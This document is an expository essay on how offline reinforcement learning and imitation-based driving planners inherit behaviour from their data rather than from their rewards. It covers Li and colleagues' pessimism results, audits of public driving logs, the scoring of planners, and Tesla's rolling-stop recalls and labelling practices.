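Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem that nobody gave it:

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

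Here r̃ is the reward in the data, whether or not it is correct, and V_r̃(π) is the expected total of that reward under policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The cost c(s,a) is 1 if action a never occurs in situation s in the data and 0 otherwise. The algorithm collects as much of the stated reward as it can using only actions that occur in the data for the same situation.

Whether this gives good behaviour depends on how much the policies that stay inside differ from one another. Let r be the true reward, π* the best policy for it, and R̃ a set of possible wrong rewards. Let Π(r̃,δ) contain every policy that comes within δ of solving the problem above. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if, for every δ ≥ 0,

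max over r̃ in R̃, max over π in Π(r̃,δ) of [V_r(π*) − V_r(π)] ≤ ε + O(δ)

where O(δ) is an allowance that shrinks in proportion to δ. Someone may pick the worst reward in the set and the worst policy that nearly solves the problem for it, and that policy will still lose at most about ε against the best one. A small ε means a strong bias, and the bias is infinite when ε is zero. "Positive" means favourable to the true reward, so the same recordings can be positively biased for one purpose and useless for another.

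The paper also offers a practical estimate, which divides the best possible score by the gap between that score and the lowest score under the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, for the hopper's medium set and 1.7 for halfcheetah's medium-expert set. The hopper's expert set has no gap, so the estimate is infinite.

### How this differs from cloning

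A clone reproduces the proportions in the data, while a pessimistic system with a wrong reward is influenced more by where the data end. If the recordings include a hopper stumbling, the clone will stumble about as often as the collector did, but the pessimistic system will avoid stumbling because the recording stops there.

A clone can also behave better than an offline system. If a skilled driver runs one red light in a hundred and never crashes, a clone would run about one in a hundred. An offline system whose reward happened to favour running red lights could run every one, because the data include that action. Li and colleagues note more generally that cloning can learn well from an expert who rarely takes very bad actions, although such data have no positive bias.

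Halfcheetah recordings don't end on failure and all last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. On the medium dataset, training with the wrong rewards gave scores of 41 to 43, about the same as the behavior-cloned policy's 42. Only the true reward raised the score, to 51.

### Where the wrong rewards failed

Variety in the data weakens the effect. Halfcheetah's medium-expert set contains many ways to complete a run, with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and ATAC's score there fell from 91.5 to between 41 and 46. The reward also mattered on the hopper's medium-replay set, where PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the reversed one. The hopper stayed up for the full 1,000 steps in both cases, and a score of 31 is about what it earns by standing still for a whole run. The learner's early attempts presumably included ways to stay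 up without travelling, and the reversed reward favoured them.

Some failures have a different cause. CQL, the conservative method from the gambling tasks, dropped from 81.4 on walker2d's medium set to between 1 and 15 under the wrong rewards. But it also dropped to 2.1 with the true reward after the team deleted the falls, so the deletion seems to explain most of the drop. Li and colleagues suspect that the deletion made training unstable.

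The successes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the team used the true reward for tuning. For each dataset and each reward, it tried up to four settings for the strength of pessimism and kept the one that scored best on the true reward. An engineer without a correct reward couldn't tune a system this way.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, independently found much the same pattern. They replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average. On the hopper's medium dataset, an algorithm called AWR scored 964 and 1,193 respectively, compared with 1,152 using the true reward. In a medium-sized maze, its score fell from 134.6 to between 30 and 35. The maze data came from a planner that travelled to random places, so the recordings favoured no destination. With a zero reward, AWR reduces to plain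 cloning, which can explain the hopper result without a survival instinct.

### Safe conduct that nobody specified, or an instruction with no effect

One hopeful reading of the hopper results is that recordings can supply caution that a designer forgot to write down, since the agents stayed upright even though a zero reward doesn't penalise falling. Li and colleagues also tried to use this effect deliberately. They took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleted every step that incurred a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16, while the best specialised safety method for each task, chosen in hindsight, did so on seven.

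That approach failed on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, where ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The supporting theory guarantees safety only if some safe policy can stay within the remaining data, and it does not account for the difficulty of finding that policy. Agents also learn caution only about what the recordings avoid. Those trained on the hopper data learned not to fall because falling ended the run, and they would have learned nothing about a hazard that did not end it.

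The other reading of these results treats the reversed reward as an instruction from a designer who wants the hopper to stop travelling, although that reward also penalises staying up. PSPI still scored 89.4 with it on the medium set, so the robot kept going. On the medium-replay set, the same algorithm produced a hopper that stood still. The algorithm could use the reward to select among recorded behaviours, but the narrower medium set contained almost no variety.

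The same holds at the stop sign. A reward for stopping can make an offline system stop every time, even if only one driver in ten stops in the data. If no driver stops, a pessimistic system will treat stopping as an action with unknown results, and a better reward may not change its behavior.

The experiments support both readings when the data is narrow, especially if failure ends the recording, but support neither when the data is varied. Li and colleagues also warn that offline systems may absorb racial and gender biases that new reward labels can't easily correct. The mechanism makes this plausible, but they didn't test it. Their data came from programs built to do the task well, and the experimenters supplied the bad rewards. Testing the warning would require a sound reward and recordings full of a habit the designer wants to remove.

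Other work suggests that a new reward can lead an agent to behavior its data never shows in full, if the data contains the parts. Shin and colleagues took recordings of a point moving between random places in an open maze and trained a reward on a person's choices between pairs of short clips. The resulting agent circled the maze counter-clockwise by combining shorter movements from the recordings, none of which contained a full circuit.

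When recordings mix safe and unsafe conduct, engineers can add examples of what to avoid. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) combines a large set of successful runs of varying safety with a small set marked as undesirable. The paper's real-world example of undesirable conduct is drivers running red lights. The method trains a model to give the marked runs a higher penalty, then trains a system to imitate the large set while keeping that penalty under a limit. It beat the best earlier method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 with little loss of performance, but it still needs recordings of better conduct to copy.

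### Newer benchmarks

Li and colleagues recommend that anyone testing an offline algorithm also train it on wrong rewards to see how much of its score comes from the data. This check is especially important for researchers who infer rewards from people's preferences, because a method that learned the wrong preference could still score well. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests each of its datasets with the zero, random and negative rewards before using it. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets because agents can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mostly avoids D4RL because agents can do well on it with such rewards.

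Another remedy is to separate the reward from the collector's purpose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses the OGBench benchmark, where each environment has five goals, and relabels the same recordings with a reward for each goal in turn. A habit that helps with one goal is then less likely to help with all five.

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that D4RL remains the default benchmark. It regenerates D4RL's tasks on current software and adds new robot recordings. On the new hopper data, plain cloning averaged 95.4 and five methods that use the reward averaged between 94.5 and 96.1. In mazes with a four-legged robot, cloning averaged 47.0 and the best method 72.8. These results fit the idea that the reward has little effect when the data are narrow, but the evidence is indirect because these runs used the true rewards.

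Li and colleagues conclude that a large, varied dataset may be unnecessary and can even hurt when the reward is poor. But *OGBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark with several goals, reports that removing the random noise from an expert's recorded movements cut success at picking up and placing a cube from 99% to 6%. The noise had shown the system a wider range of situations. Narrowing the data to protect an agent from a bad reward can therefore leave it helpless a short distance from the expert's path, but broadening the data to prevent this gives the agent more behaviors to choose from based on the reward, whether that reward is good or bad.

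## How people drive in public driving logs, and what planners copy

The experiments with wrong rewards used recordings of programs built to do a task well. Logs of ordinary traffic are a better place to look for habits a designer might not want, since people speed and follow too closely. Several companies have released such logs. In most of them, a car with cameras and laser scanners records its own movement and estimates the position of every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Researchers use these logs to train planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path over the next few seconds.

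### What the audits counted

*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) audited four datasets. Three are openly available and come from recording cars. The fourth, DeepUrban, comes from drone footage, and access to it is restricted. The team cut the logs into 11-second scenes and counted the road users who crossed certain thresholds. The table gives their shares in the training data, or in all the data for DeepUrban.

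| Dataset | Recorded from | Faster than 14 m/s | Speeding up or braking above 6 m/s² | Under 2 seconds from a collision | Over a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | car | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| nuPlan | car | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.00% | 0.88% |
| Argoverse 2 | car | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.42% | 0.78% |
| DeepUrban | drone | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% |

For the speed column, the team counted anything above 14 m/s as a violation on every road, so the column doesn't measure speeding. That threshold is about 50 km/h, a common urban limit. nuPlan contains speeds of up to 35 m/s (126 km/h), which Kurenkov and colleagues consider plausible for its scenes, so some of its roads are presumably fast. A driver doing a legal 90 km/h on one of those roads counts as a violation, while a driver doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone does not.

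The shares are also hard to interpret because they cover all road users (40.9 million in Lyft's training data), most of whom never come near a cyclist. It therefore means little that only 0.01% of those in nuPlan and Argoverse 2 came within 1.5 metres of one to the side. At least a quarter of the sideways distances the team measured were below 1.5 metres in every dataset except Lyft, but these were not necessarily close passes. The typical car was about 7 metres ahead of or behind the cyclist, and a car that patiently follows a cyclist also has almost no sideways distance.

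A planner copies the driver of the recording car and treats everyone else as part of the situation. The shares matter more for models that predict what other road users will do.

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, scored speeding by degree instead of using a flat threshold. They used Waymo's motion dataset, which covers six US cities and gives a speed limit for most lanes. Each driver's speed score is the limit divided by the actual speed, capped at 1. The average was 0.967, and more than 60% of drivers kept strictly to the limit. If 60% scored 1, the other 40% averaged about 0.92, or roughly 9% over the limit. Scores below 0.75 were rare. Bogdoll and colleagues take this to mean that drivers seldom exceed the limit by more than 25%, but by their own formula a score of 0.75 means a third over the limit.

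The average leaves out cars travelling below 80% of the speed limit, to exclude queues and parked cars. This also excludes people who choose to drive slowly, so the average describes only drivers near or above the limit.

The following-distance score divides the gap ahead by the distance the car would cover in three seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a 24-metre gap scores 24/30, or 0.8. The average was 0.867, and just over half of drivers kept the full distance. The three-second rule is recommended practice in the United States, so a driver who stays two seconds back scores 0.67 but may not be breaking any law.

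*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German traffic rules into logical formulas and checks recordings of one merge in Germany and one in China against them. Drivers were closer than the safe distance to the car in front about 8% of the time at the German merge and about 4% at the Chinese one. At both merges, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind.

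The 8% depends heavily on an assumed reaction time of one second. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap only as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 15 m/s, that is 15 metres with a one-second reaction time and zero with no reaction time. An earlier study found far fewer violations, which Esterle and colleagues attribute to its leaving out reaction time. Esterle's team hadn't yet checked for false positives, and a single merge in a dataset that focuses on dense traffic can't represent German driving in general.

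### Telling a bad driver from a bad measurement

Some of the worst driving recorded in these logs is an error in the data. The Lyft data contain speeds of almost 100 m/s (360 km/h), and cars more than 3 metres over a solid line, probably because the tracking software misjudged their heading or size. In Waymo's motion data, Bogdoll and colleagues found vehicles that overlapped, which their formula counts as extreme tailgating.

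Smaller errors are harder to notice. Kurenkov and colleagues calculated speed from the change in position between frames, and acceleration from the change in speed, at ten frames per second. Suppose a car moves steadily but one recorded position is 3 centimetres too far forward. The calculated speed is then 0.3 m/s too high in one step and 0.3 m/s too low in the next. The car appears to slow by 0.6 m/s in a tenth of a second, which is braking at 6 m/s², the audit's threshold. Errors of this size could explain much of the harsh braking in the Lyft and Argoverse 2 data and its absence from the drone data, although the roads and traffic also differed.

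An auditor can test such cases, because real behaviour has consequences that a measurement error lacks. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second slows by 3 m/s, and the following frames will show the lower speed. After a one-frame error, they will show the car's speed unchanged. Two cars that really overlapped would have crashed, so they would not both continue at 50 km/h. If a car appears to point 30 degrees away from its direction of travel on a straight road, the tracking software has probably got its heading wrong, and any line crossing calculated from that heading is suspect.

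The auditor can check the recording car better because its own instruments measure its speed and acceleration accurately. The auditor can compare those readings with the values calculated from positions to see how much of the harsh braking appears in both. This car is also the most important one to check, because a planner will copy its driver.

Sometimes drivers appear to break a rule because the formula for it is wrong. Esterle and colleagues say that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate such a mistake, and replaying human driving helped them find errors in their definitions. An auditor can also change the assumed reaction time or speed threshold and recount the violations.

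Deleting everything extreme instead of running these checks would remove examples that a planner needs. A filter that removes all braking above 6 m/s², for instance, would remove drivers who braked hard for a child along with the sensor errors.

### Continuing as before

None of these audits involved training a planner, so they can't show whether one would pick up the habits they found. The usual test of an imitating planner measures the average distance between its path and the one in the log, and a planner can do well on it while learning very little about driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo, cites earlier studies of nuScenes, a dataset designed mainly for recognising objects. Those studies found that extrapolating the car's past motion gave strong results without any camera images.

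This works because nothing much happens in most driving. A car moving steadily at 10 m/s will probably be 30 metres further on in three seconds, whatever surrounds it. The regularity is a quirk, since it serves no goal of the driver's. A planner that relies on it will fail when a pedestrian steps out, because the car's past motion gives no reason to brake. Once the planner controls a real car, its own earlier choices also become the motion it extrapolates, so a car that is going too fast may stay too fast. (Robot datasets contain similar shortcuts, which a later section covers.)

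Measuring distance from the log also treats the logged path as the right answer. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this lowers the score of a planner that doesn't imitate drivers. The planner calculates a path ten times a second from a ranked set of driving rules. In 150 simulated Waymo scenes, it scored an average of 0.04 percentage points lower than a replay of the recorded drive on 16 rules about safety and traffic law. It scored 10.1 points lower on two rules that measure closeness to the recorded path, where the replay gets 100 by definition, however well or badly the person drove.

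The planner drove worse in some respects despite the near-zero average. It lost 2.3 points on keeping to the speed limit and 2.9 on avoiding surfaces where cars shouldn't go.

A planner may also break rules because it never received the information needed to follow them. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) adds the rules for 34 traffic signs to a simulator and tests planners in scenes where breaking a rule offers an advantage, for example because the forbidden road is the shortest route. Standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached their destination in 2.9% to 9.0% of tests. One imitating planner, PlanT-2, improved from 5.9% to 72.3% after further training on paths that followed the rules.

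The standard planners had no explicit access to the signs, so bad examples may not fully explain their behavior. The retrained PlanT-2 received both better examples and the signs as an input, so we can't say which change helped more. Even perfectly law-abiding driving would be poor training data for a planner that can't tell which road has a no-entry sign.

### Waymo's rated paths

Xu and colleagues built their dataset to score planners by human judgement instead of by distance from the logged drive. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, each with a rare event such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. In one search of 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of what the filters found.

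Waymo's recordings include both autonomous and manual driving, so a planner that copies them is sometimes copying Waymo's own software, along with any preferences that software has.

For each event, labellers choose the moment that calls for a decision. An existing model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and sampling usually reduces these to fewer than 12. A trained rater picks three, at least one of which must be good. The rater starts each path at 10 points and deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

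These deductions are value judgements that someone wrote down. A path that breaks a traffic law but is otherwise perfect gets 8, the same score as a safe, legal path that brakes unnecessarily and hesitates, so training on the ratings doesn't teach a planner to favor the legal one.

To score a planner, the method compares its path with each rated path after 3 and 5 seconds. If the rated path has s points, the planner gets

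s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0), where d = max(Δ_lng/τ_lng, Δ_lat/τ_lat)

Here Δ_lng and Δ_lat are the distances between the two paths along and across the direction of travel, and τ_lng and τ_lat are the tolerances. The planner keeps the best of its three results. The method averages the scores at the two times and raises any final score below 4 to 4. If the rated path is worth 10, a planner within the tolerances scores 10, one that exceeds them by 20% scores 6.3, and one that exceeds them by 40% scores about 4.

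For a path that starts at 11 m/s or more, the tolerance along the road is 4 metres after 3 seconds and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. A planner can therefore drive about 5 km/h faster than the best-rated path without penalty.

The tolerances shrink at lower speeds, but may still be too wide to catch a rolling stop. For a path that starts at 5 m/s, the tolerance after 3 seconds is 2.75 metres. A car that rolls past a stop sign at 2 m/s, instead of pausing for a second, gets about 2 metres further, so it could earn full marks for matching a path that stopped.

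*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model that handles images and text to predict recorded paths and automatically written explanations of them. The training data was 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours from Waymo's dataset. The resulting planner, Poutine-Base, scored 8.12 on this scale in Waymo's validation scenes, where the logged paths scored 8.13. The same model without training on driving scored 5.59.

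The scores aren't enough to conclude that the clone is exactly as good as its demonstrators, with the same faults, because two drivers can have the same average and make different mistakes. The 8.13 score also doesn't measure the demonstrators' faults, because the raters scored other paths, and even a flawless logged path gets only 4 if it lies far enough from all three. The tolerances also hide small habits. A version of the model trained only on data from Japan, where cars keep to the left, scored 7.74 on the American scenes, which suggests that most of the score reflects general competence.

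Rowe and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the 479 validation frames that had ratings, with the rating formula as the reward. The model proposed eight paths for each frame, and training favoured the ones that scored best among the eight. This raised the score on a separate test set from 7.91 to 7.99. The gain is small, but 479 rated frames are very little data compared with 94 hours of driving. We can't tell from a single score whether the car became safer or just braked more the way the raters liked.

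Waymo told its labellers to choose a moment when the car had already begun to react, so the car's recent motion, which planners receive as an input, may also reveal the right answer. If the car has started to brake, a planner could simply continue braking. Rowe and colleagues removed past motion from the first stage of training to discourage this kind of shortcut, but restored it when they trained on Waymo's data.

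Among 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, those closest to the logged path tended to get better ratings, but only slightly. One of the closest planners got a much lower rating than most others.

### When a simulator scores another path above the driver's

Raters are expensive, and each of Waymo's scenes has only three rated paths. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to score thousands of paths per scene and trained a planner called DriveSTA on the results. Their 103,263 scenes came from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on nuPlan. In each scene, they moved the end point of the human's four-second path forwards, backwards or sideways and smoothly adjusted the rest of the path to match. The simulator then tested every variant against the logged traffic.

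The simulator scores a path as

100 × NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

Every component runs from 0 to 1. NC falls if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures time to a possible collision, and C measures comfort.

Human paths averaged 94.9, but in 61.3% of scenes some alternative scored higher. The team then kept only paths that a car could follow accurately and that had full marks for safety and comfort. Of the scenes that still had any alternatives, 55.5% had one that scored higher than the human path.

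Of the 45,413 human paths that scored below 95, all but 160 lost weighted points only on progress. A path with full marks for everything else scores below 95 if its progress is below 0.88.

These scores reflect the designers' choice to give progress a weight of 5 in the benchmark, as well as how people drove. If that weight were zero, the weighted part of nearly all these scores would be perfect. The result does show that people often drove more slowly than the formula rewards, but not whether they were cautious, polite or distracted.

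The simulator is also a poor test of caution. It replays the traffic as recorded, so a child who stayed on the pavement in the log stays there in every variant. A driver who slows down in case the child runs out loses points for guarding against something that didn't happen. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that other drivers can't react to the altered path either. The formula has no separate term for traffic lights or the speed limit, so obeying them could also lower the score unless the measure of progress allows for them.

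The search was also skewed towards faster driving. It started with end points from 5 metres behind the human driver's to 8 metres ahead, and could widen that range to 15 metres behind and 40 metres ahead. A car that ends 8 metres further ahead after four seconds has driven about 7 km/h faster on average.

Xu and colleagues make a related objection to this formula, arguing that comfort should matter less in an emergency. They also point out that the formula heavily penalizes a car for leaving the road, even when that might be a sensible way to avoid a crash, and that time to collision is hard to measure for something like a flock of birds.

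So the 61.3% reflects the formula's priorities more than the drivers'. Some of those drivers were probably slow for no good reason, and a planner would be better off not copying them. Someone could estimate how many by checking where they lost progress. If it was mostly near parked cars and crossings, caution is the likelier explanation, whereas slowness on empty roads would suggest habit or inattention. Tests in a simulator where the child sometimes does run out would show whether the caution was worth the lost progress.

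A planner trained on scored alternatives learns the scoring formula's priorities along with any real improvements. In the first stage of training, the full recipe raised DriveSTA's score from 93.9 to 94.8. A planner can also get worse in ways the formula doesn't measure. When the team added synthetic scenes, the planner's score on a harder benchmark rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but a measure of how well successive plans agree fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in one part of the test. Training had scored each plan separately, so it did not reward agreement between them.

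A planner can also rely less on human driving. In *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a search procedure first proposes paths that look safe, and a model trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like one. Human habits can still influence the choice, but only among the proposed paths. An earlier system from the same line of work chose from a cruder set of paths. According to Tomov and colleagues, it inherited some of the safety problems of imitation, and its safety driver had to take over several times.

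### Learning from takeovers

A takeover marks a moment when a person disagreed with the software, information that an ordinary log lacks. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), Ren, Zeng and colleagues collected 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, with 30 seconds of driving before and after each one. Over a third concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, so a takeover doesn't always mean the car was in danger.

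Logs in which a driver takes over from the software cause problems for a planner trained to copy them. If the driver steps in late, the log contains the software's mistake followed by the driver's correction, and the planner learns to make the mistake and correct it late. If the driver steps in when nothing was wrong, the planner learns to avoid a good manoeuvre.

Ren and colleagues therefore revised the examples before training on them. For the six seconds before each takeover, they generated alternatives by moving the driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the software's plans. They trained a second model to score these paths. It learned to give higher scores to paths close to the recorded one in normal driving, and to give the recorded path a lower score when a takeover was about to happen. An alternative replaced the recorded path only if it scored clearly higher,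 which happened about a third of the time. If the takeover had been unnecessary, the software's original plan could score highest.

They tested the resulting planners in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The table gives the share of scenes each planner completed successfully, overall and for three of the five scene types.

| Planner | Another car cuts in | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Left turn across traffic | All scenes |
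|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 86.94% | 40.82% | 42.55% | 70.87% |
| Trained to copy the takeover logs | 84.90% | 38.78% | 63.83% | 75.30% |
| Trained on the revised examples | 92.65% | 51.02% | 72.34% | 81.60% |

Copying the takeovers directly helped overall, despite their flaws. It did worse than the deployed planner in the first two types of scene, but only by about five scenes in the first and one in the second, which is weak evidence that direct copying does harm. There is stronger evidence that the revised examples work better than direct copying, with a difference of 37 scenes.

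Much of that advantage came from acting earlier. When the team moved corrections only half a second earlier, the planner succeeded in 75.25% of scenes, compared with 81.48% when they allowed shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. The drivers supplied the corrections, but the researchers decided that they should have come sooner. That seems reasonable when a pedestrian is in the road. The tests can't show whether the planner also learned to brake unnecessarily, because a run counted as a success if the planner produced a valid path and the car hit nothing.

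## Rolling stops and speeding in Tesla's driving software

Tesla trains its driving software on video from its customers' cars and sells it as Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. Cars using it have rolled through stop signs and exceeded speed limits, as many people do. When US regulators first objected to the rolling stops, the cause was a rule that Tesla had written, not behavior the software had copied from drivers.

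### A rolling stop that Tesla programmed

In October 2020, Tesla sent an update to a small group of customers testing FSD. One new feature let cars roll through all-way stops, junctions where traffic from every direction must stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions for using it. The driver had to enable the feature in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at under 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition wasn't met, the car stopped completely.

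Someone at Tesla picked these thresholds and decided that rolling through a quiet junction was acceptable. The engineers may have had human drivers in mind, but they wrote the preference into the software as a rule, so the car did not inherit it from demonstration data. The AI Incident Database's *Report 1688* links the feature to a driving mode called "Aggressive", which makes it a product setting.

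Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, then decided to recall the 53,822 cars that had it. Its notice to customers, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, although it followed both meetings. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla switched the feature off with a software update. Engineers can easily disable a written rule this way, but a habit learned from millions of recordings is harder to remove because no single line of code produces it.

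A larger recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 cars. According to Fortune (2023), FSD could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely and ignore speed limits. This time NHTSA asked for the recall, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). The software in these cars still relied heavily on written rules, so a system's incomplete stops and speeding do not by themselves show that it learned them from people.

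### From written rules to copied driving

Tesla's older software identified lanes, signals and other road users, then applied rules that engineers had written in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes the change to a neural network that chooses a path based on what people did in similar situations. By early 2023 the network had processed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The team found that it worked poorly with fewer than a million clips and very well after about 1.5 million.

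Tesla released the new approach to customers as version 12. Chen, in *Tesla's New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, quotes Tesla describing it as a single network "trained on millions of video clips". The network took over city driving first, and Tesla extended it to the rest of the software only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Speeding on a motorway before then could therefore still have come from written rules.

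Musk demonstrated an early build in a livestream in August 2023 with Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk saying that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction, the car slowed for the sign but did not stop, and drove over the painted line. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

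The 0.5% figure comes from the company and depends on what counts as stopping. Under a strict threshold, a car that slows to half a mile per hour hasn't stopped. The figure could also depend on whether a car counts as stopping at the sign if it stops behind another car and then rolls over the line. The audits of public logs can't be used to check the figure because they cover speeds, gaps and lane crossings, not stops. Still, a company has little reason to invent such a figure while explaining why its car did not stop.

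If both statements are accurate, rolling stops in version 12 are a good example of an inherited value. The drivers in the data preferred to keep moving, nobody told the network to do the same, and Tesla had to train against the habit. The older software, by contrast, rolled through stops only because Tesla had added that behavior.

The roll in the livestream is weaker evidence because it happened once, in an unfinished build. The same car almost ran a red light before Musk intervened. Few people would run a red light on purpose, so the build also made mistakes, and the roll may have been one of them.

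### Why full stops had to be over-represented

Suppose the 0.5% figure is right and every approach to a stop sign looks alike to the network. A clone of these drivers would stop at one sign in 200, and a system that always took the most likely action would never stop. Asking for a safe trip would barely help, as the invented stop-sign example showed. The engineers therefore have to change the proportions in the data. If they count each recording of a full stop w times, the share of approaches on which the clone stops is

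0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

| Weight on each full stop (w) | Share of approaches on which the clone stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 199 | 50% |
| 1,791 | 90% |
| 19,701 | 99% |
| 198,801 | 99.9% |

A system that always takes its most likely action would need a weight only slightly above 199 to stop every time. One that samples from its probabilities would need a far higher weight, and would still sometimes roll.

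Counting the same few clips of full stops thousands of times can lead a network to memorise those junctions. Throwing away rolling stops avoids this but leaves little data. A million approaches contain 5,000 full stops, and for these to make up 99% of the data, an engineer could keep only about 50 of the 995,000 rolling stops. Collecting 100,000 different full stops would take about 20 million approaches. Tesla had almost two million cars that could record video, so this was feasible.

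The choice of clips also affects what a network learns. Drivers presumably stop fully more often when another car is coming, so a collection of full stops would over-represent busy junctions. A network trained on it could learn to stop for traffic but roll through empty junctions, where the law also requires a stop. The most useful clips would show drivers stopping fully at empty junctions, and these are probably the rarest. The clips would also include other habits of careful drivers, such as a long pause before pulling away, which the network could copy.

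Kothari's account doesn't explain how Tesla trained the system to stop. The company could have reweighted its customers' clips, hired drivers to record full stops, simulated them, or combined these methods. Whichever it did, the preference for stopping came from regulators, and Tesla deliberately put it into the data.

### Who decided what good driving was

Tesla trained on a selection of its customers' driving. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, told Isaacson that the network would be better than an average driver because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

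Passengers give Uber drivers their star ratings, so this standard favours a ride that feels smooth, prompt and calm. It gives less weight to people outside the car and to laws that passengers don't mind the driver bending. Musk chose the standard, and each labeller had to interpret it.

Such a filter would remove reckless and clumsy driving, but it would keep most habits that good drivers share. If only one driver in 200 stops fully, labellers who rejected every rolling stop would have discarded almost every clip with a stop sign. Tesla's need for separate training on stop signs suggests that the labellers did not reject every rolling stop. The account of the filter comes from Tesla's staff, who had reason to make the method sound selective.

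Driving software should sometimes copy drivers who break a rule. In a demonstration for Musk, the network steered around bins, upturned cones and debris. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach* reports that learning from people let the car avoid obstacles even when this meant breaking some rules. Most people would approve of a driver crossing a solid line to get past debris. A labeller who accepts a clip of this needs to distinguish it from a rolling stop, but can't do so from the term "five-star" alone. According to the same article, a US regulator was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy habits such as creeping at stop signs.

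Other instructions reportedly went further. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla labellers in 2024, and some said they were told to ignore signs that ban U-turns or right turns on a red light, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. "Ignore" meant not training the system to obey the signs, according to the original passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*. One former worker thought the aim was to make the car drive like a person instead of a robot that only follows rules.

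If this account is accurate, whoever wrote the instructions put local custom above the posted rule, and the network would turn on red about as often as the drivers in its clips. However, the worker was guessing at the motive, and there may be another explanation. A batch could include clips from several countries with different road rules, so a manager may have left these signs to another team. Tesla had not responded to the claims when Driving.co.uk published *Tesla insider says working for Elon Musk's Autopilot-training team is like being part of 'dystopian company'*.

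An earlier Business Insider investigation examined whose driving received attention. It drew on more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one anonymous. According to Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers*, they said staff meticulously scrutinized clips from Musk's cars and worked specifically on routes around his companies' offices. Three workers described a system that prioritized "VIP" drivers, who were likely to post videos of their trips. One former employee called the special treatment of Musk's car dishonest. Others defended the attention to influencers because they push the software to its limits and expose problems worth fixing.

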